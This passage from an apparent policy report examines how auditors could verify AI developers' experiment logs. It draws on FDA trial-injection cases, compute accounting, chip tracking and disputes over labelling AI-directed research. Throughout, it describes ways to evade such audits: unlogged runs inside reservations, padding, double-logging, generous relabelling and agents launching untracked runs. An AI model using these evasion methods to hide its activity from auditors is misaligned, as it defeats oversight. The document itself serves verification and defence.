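A developer can take this choice away from researchers by having the scheduler write the start entry for every job. This would prevent most accidental omissions. It would still miss separate runs that an agent launches inside one long reservation, programs that somebody starts by logging in to a machine directly, and anything run on a machine that an administrator has taken out of the scheduler's pool.

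The strictest safeguard is a cluster that starts a job only after the log server confirms the job's entry, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. But browser makers enforce that rule on other companies, while a developer would be enforcing this one on itself, and its administrators could temporarily switch off the check. Baker and colleagues describe a tamper-proof server that would be harder to evade because it stops working if its owner breaks the rules. Nobody has built such a server for AI chips. Even with one, a researcher could log one experiment and use part of the reserved time for another.

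### Unreported tests in drug laboratories

Drug makers have faced the problem of incomplete records for years, and the FDA publishes many of its findings. A manufacturer has to test each batch and keep "complete data derived from all tests". Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations also requires audit trails for electronic records, which automatically record who created, changed or deleted a file and when.

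Many of the tests use chromatography. An analyst injects a small sample into an instrument that separates its ingredients, and software draws a chart that the analyst uses to calculate the amount of each ingredient. The batch passes if the result is within a set range, called the specification. Each injection resembles a training run, since a machine does the work and produces a file, and a person decides what goes into the official record.

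Some analysts first secretly injected a sample from a batch to see whether it would pass, which FDA calls a trial injection. The analyst could repeat the test officially if this unofficial result was good, or try again if it was bad and report only a passing result.

A few hidden attempts can make a large difference. Suppose a bad batch has a 20% chance of passing a test. If the analyst allows up to five attempts, the chance that it passes at least once rises to 67%. In either case, the official record would contain one genuine, unaltered, accurately recorded test.

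#### Three warning letters

DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Apotex Receives FDA Warning Letter* reports that the generic drug maker Apotex received the letter about its Bangalore plant, which inspectors visited from 23 June to 1 July 2014. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, managers admitted that employees in both quality-control laboratories had often made trial injections before the ones they reported. The hidden records included failing results. FDA found that the company had not investigated these results until the inspectors identified the excluded records, as quoted in Rx-360's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2018).

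The second letter, FDA's *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026), concerns a factory in Willowbrook, Illinois. Analysts used set-aside positions in the instruments for trial injections. In one case, two trial results for a skin solution were outside the specification. The analyst repeated the test at another position, got a passing result and reported that one. The laboratory notebook had no record of how the analyst had prepared the failing samples.

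Inspectors found charts from the set-aside positions still on the system, an activity log listing two years of samples run from one such position, and deleted test sequences in the computer's recycle bin. Analysts had administrator rights, so they could delete data. They also shared a login for some equipment, so the records couldn't show who had done what. The company's written procedure for one type of instrument required a trial injection and described it as "only for information purposes".

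An analyst at Shimoga Chemicals in Maharashtra, India, got a failing result for a batch of clomiphene citrate, a fertility drug, and didn't report it. The batch record contained a different result. According to FDA's *Shimoga Chemicals MARCS-CMS 727904* (2026), the company's quality staff never reviewed the electronic data, and the company shipped the batch to the United States. The company also admitted discarding printouts. It recalled the drug in May 2026, and in June FDA put all the company's drugs on an import alert.

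Other companies disguised their trial injections. RAPS reports that analysts at Wockhardt appeared to have labelled them as standards, the reference samples that laboratories use to check their instruments. The company also deleted its trial data after FDA had found problems at another of its plants. PharmTech describes a plant in India where staff had created an unauthorised data folder called "WASH", supposedly for injections of blank solvent that clean the instrument. Another company kept a folder called "Test" without an audit trail, so, according to FDA's letter, reproduced by the software company Ofni Systems, it couldn't establish what analysts had injected, who had done it or when the files had been deleted.

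#### What FDA now requires

FDA requires laboratories to retain and review all data, including obvious errors and failed tests, and doesn't accept a separate category of unofficial tests. A company may disregard a result only after it investigates and documents a scientific reason, and the original result stays in the record. FDA also expects laboratory software to save data after each injection, including aborted ones, rather than only at the end of a series. The people who administer the system should be independent of those responsible for its contents.

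After a violation, FDA asks for more than a corrected record. It told Ava to provide an independent review of every trial injection from the last five years, with all the results, and to state whether any affected batches were still on the market. It told both Ava and Shimoga to investigate omissions and deletions company-wide and to interview current and former employees. It also asked them to commit to yearly outside audits for at least two years.

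#### Lessons for an experiment log

In these cases, audit trails did not ensure complete records. Some systems had none, and analysts could delete data from others. In Ava's laboratory, the audit trail for one instrument showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, although a paper usage log listed tests on those days. An analyst said that the instrument often crashed. The discrepancy alone didn't establish whether the software had failed or the tests had never taken place.

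The hidden tests left files and log entries that the analysts didn't remove. AI researchers' hidden runs would probably leave similar traces, such as saved models, error messages and entries in each machine's own system log. An auditor could collect these from a random selection of machines and look for programs that ran without an entry in the experiment log. This requires the kind of access that FDA has by law, and an auditor who receives only the developer's log can't do it.

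A record without failures can be a warning sign. Shimoga had documented no investigations of failed results in at least two years, although inspectors found several events that should have led to one. About 40% of jobs failed on the Shanghai AI Laboratory's clusters, so an auditor should be suspicious of a log with 12,000 runs and no crashes.

The cases also suggest that a log shouldn't exempt test runs. Many clusters have a special queue for short trials of new code. If runs in that queue don't need log entries, researchers can use it to look for good results and then repeat only the best runs in the logged queue.

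Warning letters describe only companies that inspectors caught, so they don't show how many others hid tests successfully. They are also an imperfect guide to AI research, because an analyst who repeats a failed test is breaking a well-known rule, while an AI researcher who tries twenty settings and keeps one is doing ordinary research. Unlogged AI runs could therefore be common even in a company where nobody wants to deceive an auditor.

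### Balancing compute supply against use

An experiment left out of the logs still uses chip time, and a developer's chips can supply only a limited amount of it each month. In compute accounting, an auditor compares the compute that the chips could have supplied with the compute that the logged runs used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how a data centre could do this. It would keep a registry of what its chips did, let outsiders check it, and then show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run.

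Baker and colleagues propose the same comparison with measurements from outside the chips, such as readings from electricity meters on each server's power supply. They use chip-hours partly because cloud companies already bill by them.

Suppose that a developer has 20,000 GPUs and that the month has 30 days, or 720 hours.

1. The chips could supply 20,000 × 720 = 14,400,000 GPU-hours.
2. The logged runs used 13,392,000 GPU-hours, or 93% of the supply.
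3. The remainder is 14,400,000 − 13,392,000 = 1,008,000 GPU-hours.
4. The auditor asks what the developer could have done with the remainder.

A hidden training run on 2,000 GPUs for the whole month would need 2,000 × 720 = 1,440,000 GPU-hours, which is more than that month's unexplained hours. The pre-training run in the earlier example needs 28 million GPU-hours, so it would take 28 months using only the unexplained hours.

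The remainder has room for 12,600 small experiments that each use 8 GPUs for 10 hours, or 80 GPU-hours. That is more than the 12,000 experiments that the developer in the running example reported for an entire quarter. If the developer had hidden 12,600 experiments directed by people, its AI-directed share would be less than 20% instead of the reported 40%.

The auditor can reduce the room for hidden work by explaining more of the supply.

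| Share of supply that logs explain | Unexplained GPU-hours | Largest hidden run lasting all month | Hidden experiments of 80 GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2,880,000 | 4,000 GPUs | 36,000 |
| 93% | 1,008,000 | 1,400 GPUs | 12,600 |
| 99% | 144,000 | 200 GPUs | 1,800 |
| 99.9% | 14,400 | 20 GPUs | 180 |

Even a log that accounted for an implausible 99.9% of the compute supply would leave room for 180 unrecorded experiments. Baker and colleagues report that Meta saw throughput vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. A 1% variation in this cluster equals 144,000 GPU-hours, enough for 1,800 experiments. Balancing logged compute against supply is therefore a good check on large hidden runs but a poor one on small hidden experiments.

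The method was built for the first of these tasks. Baker and colleagues want to monitor the use of thousands of chips for several months without intruding on smaller work, and they expect measurements from outside the chips to suit cases where a small undeclared fraction of the computing isn't a major concern. Scher and Thiergart favour a physical limit that would also leave small workloads unchecked. Groups of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections to one another and very slow connections to everything else. Such a group couldn't contribute efficiently to a much larger training run, but it could answer customers' questions or run sixteen 8-GPU experiments at once.

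#### When and where the remainder occurred

The monthly total doesn't rule out every large run. The developer could use 2,000 GPUs for 21 days, which takes exactly 1,008,000 GPU-hours, or continue a hidden run into the next month. If the same amount were unexplained in each month of a quarter, the total would be about 3 million GPU-hours, enough for two runs of 1.44 million each.

The auditor can make a hidden run harder to disguise by calculating a balance for each chip. If the unexplained hours came from ordinary gaps between jobs, they might be spread across the cluster, at about 50 per chip. A hidden run on 2,000 GPUs for 21 days would instead leave 504 unexplained hours on each of those chips and none on the other 18,000. The developer could pause the run and continue it in short gaps, but the run would need gaps on many connected chips at the same time.

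A gap of ten hours on eight chips wouldn't stand out. But balancing each chip's hours separately would expose the simple trick of assigning the same hours to two logged runs. The totals for the whole cluster could hide this if other hours were missing, but no chip can work more than 720 hours in a 720-hour month.

### Establishing the number of chips

The calculation fails if the developer has more chips than it declares. If the developer in the example had 22,000 GPUs, the 2,000 it didn't declare could complete the hidden run without changing the 93% balance.

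Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. They think inspectors could start immediately if they had access. Alternatively, chips could prove their own location, but this would require better protection against tampering. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Inspectors would verify the location and owner of randomly chosen chips along the way. Identifiers that are hard to fake, and perhaps cameras, would help. Users with only a few chips could be exempt.

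Both groups would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that a hidden site may be difficult to detect, that developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller sites, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is easier to monitor because only a few companies make them. Chips that people already own are the main difficulty, because somebody would have to find them and reconstruct their history.

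In a company audit, the auditor could start with the developer's purchase records and the chip seller's own list of deliveries. It would then need to sample in both directions. It could draw serial numbers from the seller's list and ask to see those chips, to test whether any have gone elsewhere. It could also pick chips in the data centre and look for them on the developer's list, to test whether the list omits any. If the seller's list contains 20,000 chips and the developer has moved 2,000 of them to another building, the sampling formula given earlier shows that asking to see 29 chips would give a 95% chance of requesting at least one that isn't there.

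The auditor should ask for the chips at short notice and check their identity electronically, because otherwise the developer could bring back any missing chips before the check. Purchases through a subsidiary or a second-hand dealer might not appear on the seller's list under the developer's name.

#### Shavit's proposal from 2023

Yonadav Shavit, whose work Baker and colleagues cite, also proposed, in 2023, checking chips' activity by sampling. Each chip would occasionally store a trace of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect a random selection of chips, read the traces, and ask the developer to show the training runs that had produced them. Monitoring the chip supply chain would prevent anyone from building up a secret stock of chips.

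Sampling chips at random would expose a large hidden run quickly. If 2,000 of 20,000 chips took part, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of catching a hidden experiment on eight chips, the auditor would have to read about 6,200 chips, nearly a third of the cluster. A chip would also have to store a trace during the ten hours the experiment ran. Like balancing compute, sampling is therefore weak at detecting small experiments, although it doesn't depend on explaining every hour.

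### From GPU-hours to useful work

The balance of 93% uses the GPU-hours in the developer's log. A developer could log more GPU-hours than a declared run needed and use the difference for something else.

Baker and colleagues suggest starting from the number of operations in the declared work. If an auditor knows the chip's top speed and how much of that speed the program could have achieved, it can calculate how many GPU-hours the work should have taken:

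GPU-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation here means the share of the chip's top speed that went into useful arithmetic, not the percentage of time a program was running. Suppose the developer logged one run with 10^25 operations and 4 million GPU-hours. Each chip can perform at most 7.2 × 10^18 operations an hour. At 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues describe as common for training, the run should have taken about 2.8 million GPU-hours. The other 1.2 million may have gone to hidden work, or the run may have reached only 35% utilisation.

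If the auditor accepts only 2.8 million, the unexplained remainder for the month rises from 1.0 million to 2.2 million GPU-hours, which is now large enough for the hidden run on 2,000 GPUs. The auditor can therefore claim that the balance limits large hidden runs only after checking how efficient the largest declared runs were.

The auditor can't solve this by assuming the best efficiency. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the program and hardware. At 90%, the run would explain only 1.5 million GPU-hours, and an honest developer with slower code would have to account for 2.5 million that it really used. Baker and colleagues recommend basing a realistic estimate on similar runs on similar clusters, and suggest helping developers improve slow programs. An auditor inside the company can also repeat a short segment of the run on the same cluster and time it. This shows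 whether the program is really that slow, though an engineer would still have to read the code to see whether someone had slowed it down on purpose.

Measuring electricity instead of GPU-hours introduces a different uncertainty. Training programs often repeat some calculations because recomputing a result can be faster than fetching it from memory. These repeated operations use electricity without adding to the useful total. Baker and colleagues would cap the ratio of all operations to useful ones. The problem is smaller for inference, which normally doesn't repeat calculations.

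Several programs may produce the same electricity reading. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers and two kinds of work, A and B.

| Server | Amount of A that fits the reading | Amount of B that fits the reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | 200 |
| Second | 200 | 100 |

A developer could declare 100 units of A on the first server and 100 units of B on the second when it had really done 200 units of B on the first and 200 units of A on the second. This would hide half of the work, and neither reading would contradict the declaration. The auditor could ask why the developer had chosen such an inefficient arrangement, and accept only declarations close to the most productive one.

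### Other ways to distort the balance

The developer could say that the unexplained chips were idle or broken. Repair claims are fairly easy to check. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues derived from Meta's figures, this cluster would have about 290 failures a month. If each failure took an eight-GPU server out of use for two days, repairs would explain about 110,000 GPU-hours. A developer that claims 400,000 GPU-hours of repairs should have many more repair tickets and spare-part orders than usual.

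Claims that GPUs were idle should be checked against power records from each rack. In the earlier example, a busy GPU drew at least 0.7 kilowatts more than an idle one, so a hidden experiment of 80 GPU-hours would use at least 56 kilowatt-hours extra. This is tiny compared with the whole site's consumption but could be visible on the meter of a supposedly idle rack. A researcher could avoid detection by reserving eight GPUs for 20 hours, logging one experiment, and using half of the time for another that is not logged. The rack would be expected to be busy, and the balance would contain no gap. Repeating the logged experiment would show that it needed only ten hours.

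Baker and colleagues also warn about hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors would have to look for them, and could compare the metered electricity with the building's cooling equipment and heat output.

A developer could hide secret work by logging runs that never took place, or by logging one real run twice and using the second set of hours for the secret work. Either would make the logs appear to account for all the computing hours. Repeating a random sample of logged runs would expose invented ones, and comparing saved models could expose copies.

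Padding is harder to recognise. A developer who ran trivial programs on every idle chip would raise the balance from 93% to nearly 100%. Power records might expose programs that do almost no arithmetic, but not small models trained only as padding. Storage records could help identify those models, because they may show that nobody opened the results.

A developer can rent chips from a cloud company, use a subsidiary's cluster or have a partner run the experiments. The compute records for its own data centre can still add up without this work. The best evidence of it is the cloud company's bills and its records of customers' GPU-hours. Bank payments and contracts can reveal suppliers that the developer hasn't mentioned. Contracts matter especially if a partner provides compute in exchange for shares or research results, since there may be no payment to trace.

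Financial records are also better at exposing large runs than small ones. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a hidden pre-training run of 28 million GPU-hours would cost $56 million, which is hard to leave out of a company's accounts. The run on 2,000 GPUs would cost $2.9 million. An 80 GPU-hour experiment would cost $160, which an employee could pay with a credit card and claim as an ordinary expense.

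A developer may rent out part of its own cluster, and the chip-hours its customers used would look unexplained when compared with its research log. The auditor should subtract these hours only after seeing the customers' bills. If it relied on the developer's word, the developer could attribute hidden research to a customer that had rented no chips.

### Asking the people who did the work

Some omissions may be visible only to employees. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers alongside the technical checks. They suggest that researchers and cluster administrators might know about hidden use of a declared cluster, and that builders, suppliers and finance staff might know about a secret cluster. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, so keeping one completely secret would be difficult, though a company might divide the work so that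 few people understood its purpose.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately read the declarations about their own work. An auditor of an experiment log could show each researcher the entries under their name and ask whether any runs are missing. This would catch careless omissions as well as deliberate ones. Researchers might not remember every short run, but they would probably notice if a month of work were missing.

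Hiding a small experiment takes far fewer people than hiding a large one. One researcher can start a small experiment alone, and an AI agent can start hundreds that no person remembers. The agent's saved transcripts and the files on the machines might then be the only evidence, and the developer controls both.

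## What a run was for and who directed it

Suppose the tests so far have shown that the developer's list of 12,000 runs is complete and unaltered, and that each run took place as recorded. An auditor still can't conclude from the list that AI systems directed 40% of the research, because that figure depends on a label somebody attached to each run. Such labels also determine the split between research and products, and between safety work and capabilities work, which aims to make models more able.

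Labels can change a reported figure substantially even when every record is accurate. Suppose a developer uses 10 million GPU-hours for research in a quarter. Of these, 600,000 go to runs that everyone would call safety work, and another 1.5 million go to training models to follow instructions more reliably, which makes them both safer and easier to sell. The safety share is 6% without the second group and 21% with it. Anthropic's figures for code also depend on what they include. According to The Decoder, the company's AI model, Claude, writes over 80% of Anthropic's production code, but over 90% if scripts and experimental code count too.

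### Anthropic's 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company rated its work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 no person is involved. Anthropic rated more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

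IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the ratings:

1. It collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how the tasks were done and how much of the work AI did.
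4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

The result is a share of tasks, so an auditor couldn't reproduce it by counting runs or adding up GPU-hours. The auditor would also need to know how much weight each task carries. If all 378 of the most detailed categories counted equally, Claude would have to lead 98 of them to reach 26%. Those 98 might take up half of the staff's time or a twentieth of it.

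The headline figure depends heavily on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, because more than 64% of the work was at AL3. A slightly more generous judge that moved a tenth of this work up one level would raise the figure from 26% to over 32%. The boundary may also explain part of the jump since February. If many kinds of task improved gradually but crossed into AL4 at about the same time, the share at AL4 would jump. If Anthropic rated February's work with the task list it drew from July's records, the list would omit any tasks that people had stopped doing in between.

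Using Claude as both investigator and judge makes it affordable to rate thousands of tasks, but the two could share a bias that comparing their answers wouldn't reveal, such as giving too much credit to an agent that describes its own work confidently. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index with validation by third parties. A validator would need the 15,000 task records, the weights, the judge's instructions, the exact version of the model, and the agents' transcripts (saved records of what they read, wrote and did).

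#### The safety share of compute

Anthropic also reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj notes the company's warning that compute is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, since safety research can take a lot of time but less compute than training a frontier model. A single week may also be unrepresentative, because one large training run could halve the safety share.

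An auditor can check the two percentages against each other. If the AI-driven research is part of the total, its safety compute can't exceed all the safety compute. Safety work used 12% of the AI-driven compute and 6% of the total, so AI-driven research can't have used more than about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. Job records that put its share at 80% would contradict at least one of the published figures.

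Labels can also change when others repeat them. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes the 6% to 12% as compute for "safety monitoring", which is much narrower than safety work.

### OpenAI's research intern

Also in September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher several days. The post gives several measurements but no success rate at which a system counts as an "intern", so an auditor with perfect logs could check the measurements but couldn't confirm or refute the announcement.

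Some of these measurements need few labels. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An auditor could recompute this from staff hours and the start and end times of agent sessions, but would first have to settle who belongs to the research organisation, since OpenAI uses "researcher" to include managers and people who build infrastructure. The auditor would also have to find out whether the agents' hours include waiting. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If that were true of OpenAI's agents and the 3.1 days included waiting, the agents would have worked for about 0.6 days per human day.

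Other measurements depend on labels that software assigned. OpenAI, also using a scheme from Epoch AI, sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. This is useful evidence that people still chose the direction, but the fraction is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Token counts can understate the importance of planning, because a decision to drop a research project may take 50 tokens while the code for the next one may take 50,000.

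OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The success rates exclude tasks whose real outcome the company could not establish and tasks the classifier was unsure about. If clear outcomes are more common for easy tasks, the published rates are too high for research as a whole.

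The post's account of GPU use includes some claims that software records could confirm and one that depends on intention. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the analysed training jobs fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, so the total fell by only about 2%. An auditor could confirm these changes from a record of which model each job loaded. But OpenAI also states that most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August was "intended to test" safety and security improvements. Software can't record that intention, so someone has to decide whether testing a safer training environment is safety research or part of preparing to train the next product.

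| Published figure | Who or what assigned the label | Records an auditor would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Claude | Task records, weights, judge's instructions and version, agent transcripts |
| 6% of Anthropic's research compute goes to safety | Anthropic | GPU-hours and purpose of every job from 13 to 20 July |
| 3.1 days of agent work per human day at OpenAI | Little labelling needed | Agent session times, staff hours, list of people in the research organisation |
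| Over half of OpenAI's successful 4–8 hour agent tasks needed intervention | An AI classifier | Transcripts, time estimates, task outcomes |

Scheduler records would be most useful for checking the safety share. An auditor would need transcripts to recompute the 26% or the intervention rate, and developers are probably much less willing to show those than scheduler records.

### Submitters, classifiers and auditors

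The person or agent that submits a job can label it immediately and usually has the best information about its purpose. But people copy old scripts without changing the label, or pick the first option in the menu. If safety jobs move up the queue faster, researchers will also label more of their jobs as safety work. A manager who wants a higher figure for AI-directed work can tell staff to use that label whenever an agent wrote any of the code.

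Asking people afterwards gives weaker evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

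A classifier can label every run by the same rules, but job metadata alone gives it little information about a run's purpose. A name like "eval_final_v3" doesn't show whether the evaluation was for a research question or a product launch. Transcripts contain much more information. In a study of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read each session's transcript and assign the session to one of nine modes of work. It then compared the labels with data that the tool records automatically, such as whether any lines of code had changed. This exposes some mistakes, since a session that changed no code is unlikely to have been for writing code. No comparable record exists for the origin of an idea. If two researchers agree on a plan over lunch and one of them tells an agent to "try the smaller batch size", the transcript contains only a short prompt followed by hours of independent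 work, and the classifier may attribute the plan to the agent.

Even balanced errors distort a small share. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of the AI-directed runs and 10% of the human-directed ones.

| True AI-directed share | Share the classifier reports |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 14% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 70% | 66% |

An eightfold increase from 5% to 40% would appear as a threefold one. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct this by subtracting the 10% false-positive rate from the reported share and dividing by 0.8 (1 minus both error rates). For the middle row, (42% − 10%) ÷ 0.8 gives the true 40%.

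A developer can influence a classifier's results by rewording its instructions. If different reasonable wordings give shares with a standard deviation of three percentage points, a developer that tries ten and keeps the highest will raise the share it reports by four or five points on average. The agents could also influence the result, even unintentionally, by habitually describing their plans as the user's idea or as their own.

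An auditor can estimate the share of runs directed by AI by reading a random sample of transcripts and plans. If 160 of 400 sampled runs look AI-directed, the estimate is 40%, give or take about five points. That margin covers only sampling error, and two careful readers may also disagree about the same run. If each labels 40% of the runs as AI-directed, they would agree on 52% of them by chance, so 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Before sampling, the auditor should have two people independently label the same hundred runs, and should publish how often they differ.

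METR tried something close to this when it spent 11 weeks examining AI's effect on Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remained in control of the process, and much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant. That is compatible with Claude "leading" 26% of the work, because AL4 also includes human supervision, but the two descriptions would give very different impressions if read separately.

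Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement either. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

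Access to private information doesn't settle cases near a boundary. METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

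For a published share, it is probably best to have a classifier label every run and an auditor read a few hundred transcripts to measure the classifier's errors. The auditor should choose the transcripts after the developer has finalized all the labels, using the same rules as for choosing which runs to repeat.

### Approval with one click

Suppose an AI agent notices that a model learns slowly, proposes a sweep of 12 runs, and shows the plan to a researcher. The researcher clicks "approve", and the agent launches the runs, compares the results and writes a summary. Did a person or an AI direct the sweep?

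This sweep is probably AL4 on Epoch's scale, since the agent did most of the work and a person supervised. The main thing separating it from fully autonomous research is then the approval click, which may have taken two seconds. A developer that wants to report no autonomous research could add an approval button to every plan, while one that wants to impress investors could just as truthfully describe the same sweeps as AI-directed.

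The approval tool can record details that help:

- how long the plan was on the screen before the click
- whether the researcher changed anything
- how many plans the same person approved that day
- how often that person rejects a plan

A researcher who approves 300 plans a day and never rejects one is hardly directing the work. Approval records are weaker evidence about a single plan. An expert may see at a glance that a sweep is sensible, and a plan may stay open for 40 minutes because the researcher is away from the screen.

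Replacing the single label with several would be more informative. The log could record who chose the question, who chose the settings, who launched the runs, who could have stopped them, and who drew the conclusion. In the example, the researcher could have stopped the sweep and the agent did everything else. The developer could then publish a separate share for each part. If agents launched 70% of its sweeps but chose the question in 8%, readers would learn more from those two figures than from one in between. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies track what AI systems have permission to do and how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions. A permission list would show the auditor which steps needed approval when the sweep began.

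### A precedent in tax law

Companies that claim the US research tax credit already have to document what share of their research activity was experimentation. The credit covers research on a new or improved product or process, but only if "substantially all" of the research activities on it were elements of a process of experimentation. The regulations define this as at least 80%, and companies usually measure the share by cost.

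Siemer Milling, an Illinois flour producer, claimed the research tax credit for several projects, including heat treatment of flour and work on wheat hybrids. The US Tax Court rejected the claim in *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner* (2019). The company could show that it had done tests, but it lacked records showing that it had formed hypotheses, compared alternatives, or followed a plan in which one trial's results shaped the next. An AI developer's scheduler records would have a similar weakness, since they establish that runs took place but other evidence is needed to show their purpose.

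*Little Sandy Coal Company v. Commissioner*, decided by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit in 2023, concerned a subsidiary that designed and built ships. The company argued that its vessels passed the 80% test because most of their design was new. The court held that the fraction must be based on what employees did, not on how new the product was. The company had no adequate records of how employees had divided their time between experimentation and other work, and the court would not accept arbitrary estimates. Some of the work was genuine experimentation, but without a documented numerator and denominator, nobody could tell whether it reached 80%.

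The appeals court did reject one part of the Tax Court's reasoning, the exclusion of direct supervision and support of research from the numerator. Supervisors' time can count if it was part of the experimentation. A published figure for AI-directed research also needs a rule for whether supervision counts, since a researcher who approves an agent's sweep is supervising it.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has since asked for more detail on Form 6765, which companies use to claim the credit. In a new part, Section G, companies report what information they were trying to discover for individual products and processes, with separate totals of the wages paid for direct research, supervision and support. They start with the most expensive items and continue until they have covered 80% of their research spending or reached 50 items. According to the IRS's instructions for 2025 returns, Section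 G is optional for that year and becomes mandatory for tax years beginning in 2026, with exemptions for some smaller companies.

The tax rules work because the company has the burden of proof and loses money if its records are inadequate. An auditor of AI research could apply part of this approach by reporting a range instead of guessing who directed undocumented runs. If 4,800 of 12,000 runs have evidence of AI direction, 6,000 have evidence of human direction, and 1,200 have neither, the auditor would report that AI directed between 40% and 50% of runs. The developer could narrow that range only by keeping better records. A taxpayer always wants a higher share, whereas an AI developer may want a higher share for investors and a lower one for regulators. With a range, the auditor doesn't need to know which category the developer likes least, as it would if it put every undocumented run in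 that category.

### Labels to commit at launch

If the developer records each run's labels in its start entry and sends a digest outside the company soon afterwards, it can't relabel runs at the end of the quarter to reach a figure it wants without leaving a trace, though some labels can't be settled that early.

| Recorded at launch | Source | What remains a matter of judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
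| Whether a person's or an agent's credentials launched the run | Scheduler | Whether the agent was following instructions |
| Model that the run loads | Training or inference software | Whether the run serves research or a product |
| Hash of the plan, and any approval or edits | Approval tool | Who had the idea, and whether the approval involved thought |
| Declared purpose and budget | Submitter | Whether safety work also makes the model more capable |

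The top row requires each agent to have its own credentials, since otherwise its jobs appear under a person's login.

The developer should commit the labelling method as well. Before the quarter starts, it can log the hashes of the category definitions, the weights, the classifier's version and its instructions. Then it can't try ten sets of instructions on the finished quarter and keep the best. If it finds an error in the instructions, it can publish the figure under both the old and new versions.

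Early labels don't prevent all manipulation. A start entry stops a developer from dropping runs with bad results, and an early label stops it from later adjusting the AI-directed share to an exact target, such as just above last quarter's. But a developer that wants a high share knows from the first day which label it prefers and can apply it generously to every run. Only somebody who reads the transcripts can discover that the labels were too generous.

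A run's purpose can also change for legitimate reasons. A model that began as an experiment may turn out well and go into a product six months later. The developer should log the change as it would a correction, so that an auditor can calculate the research share twice, once by each run's original purpose and once by its eventual use.

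## What the records cost

Hashing and signing records costs a large developer almost nothing. Most of the expense comes from staff time, storing material an auditor may ask to see, and any method that slows the chips.

In the table, "measured" means someone timed or counted the item on real equipment, "estimated" means a method's designers calculated it, and "assumed" means the figure is invented, as explained in the budget below. None of the figures is a seller's claim, though Anthropic measured its own prototype.

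| Method | Equipment | Slowdown | Storage | Engineering | Time to deploy | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamper-evident log | Two small servers (assumed) | Negligible: an old desktop added 1,750 entries a second (measured) | 4 GB a month for a million runs (assumed) | Two person-years (assumed) | Months (assumed) | Developer |
| Signed run records | Ordinary servers | 0.35–0.39 seconds per run (measured) | Small beside the model (measured) | Fitting research code into approved workflows (no estimate) | Prototype exists | Platform operator, which would probably charge the developer |
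| Repeating a sample of runs | The developer's own chips | 0.2% of yearly GPU-hours (assumed) | 38 petabytes (assumed) | Three person-years (assumed) | Months (assumed) | Developer |
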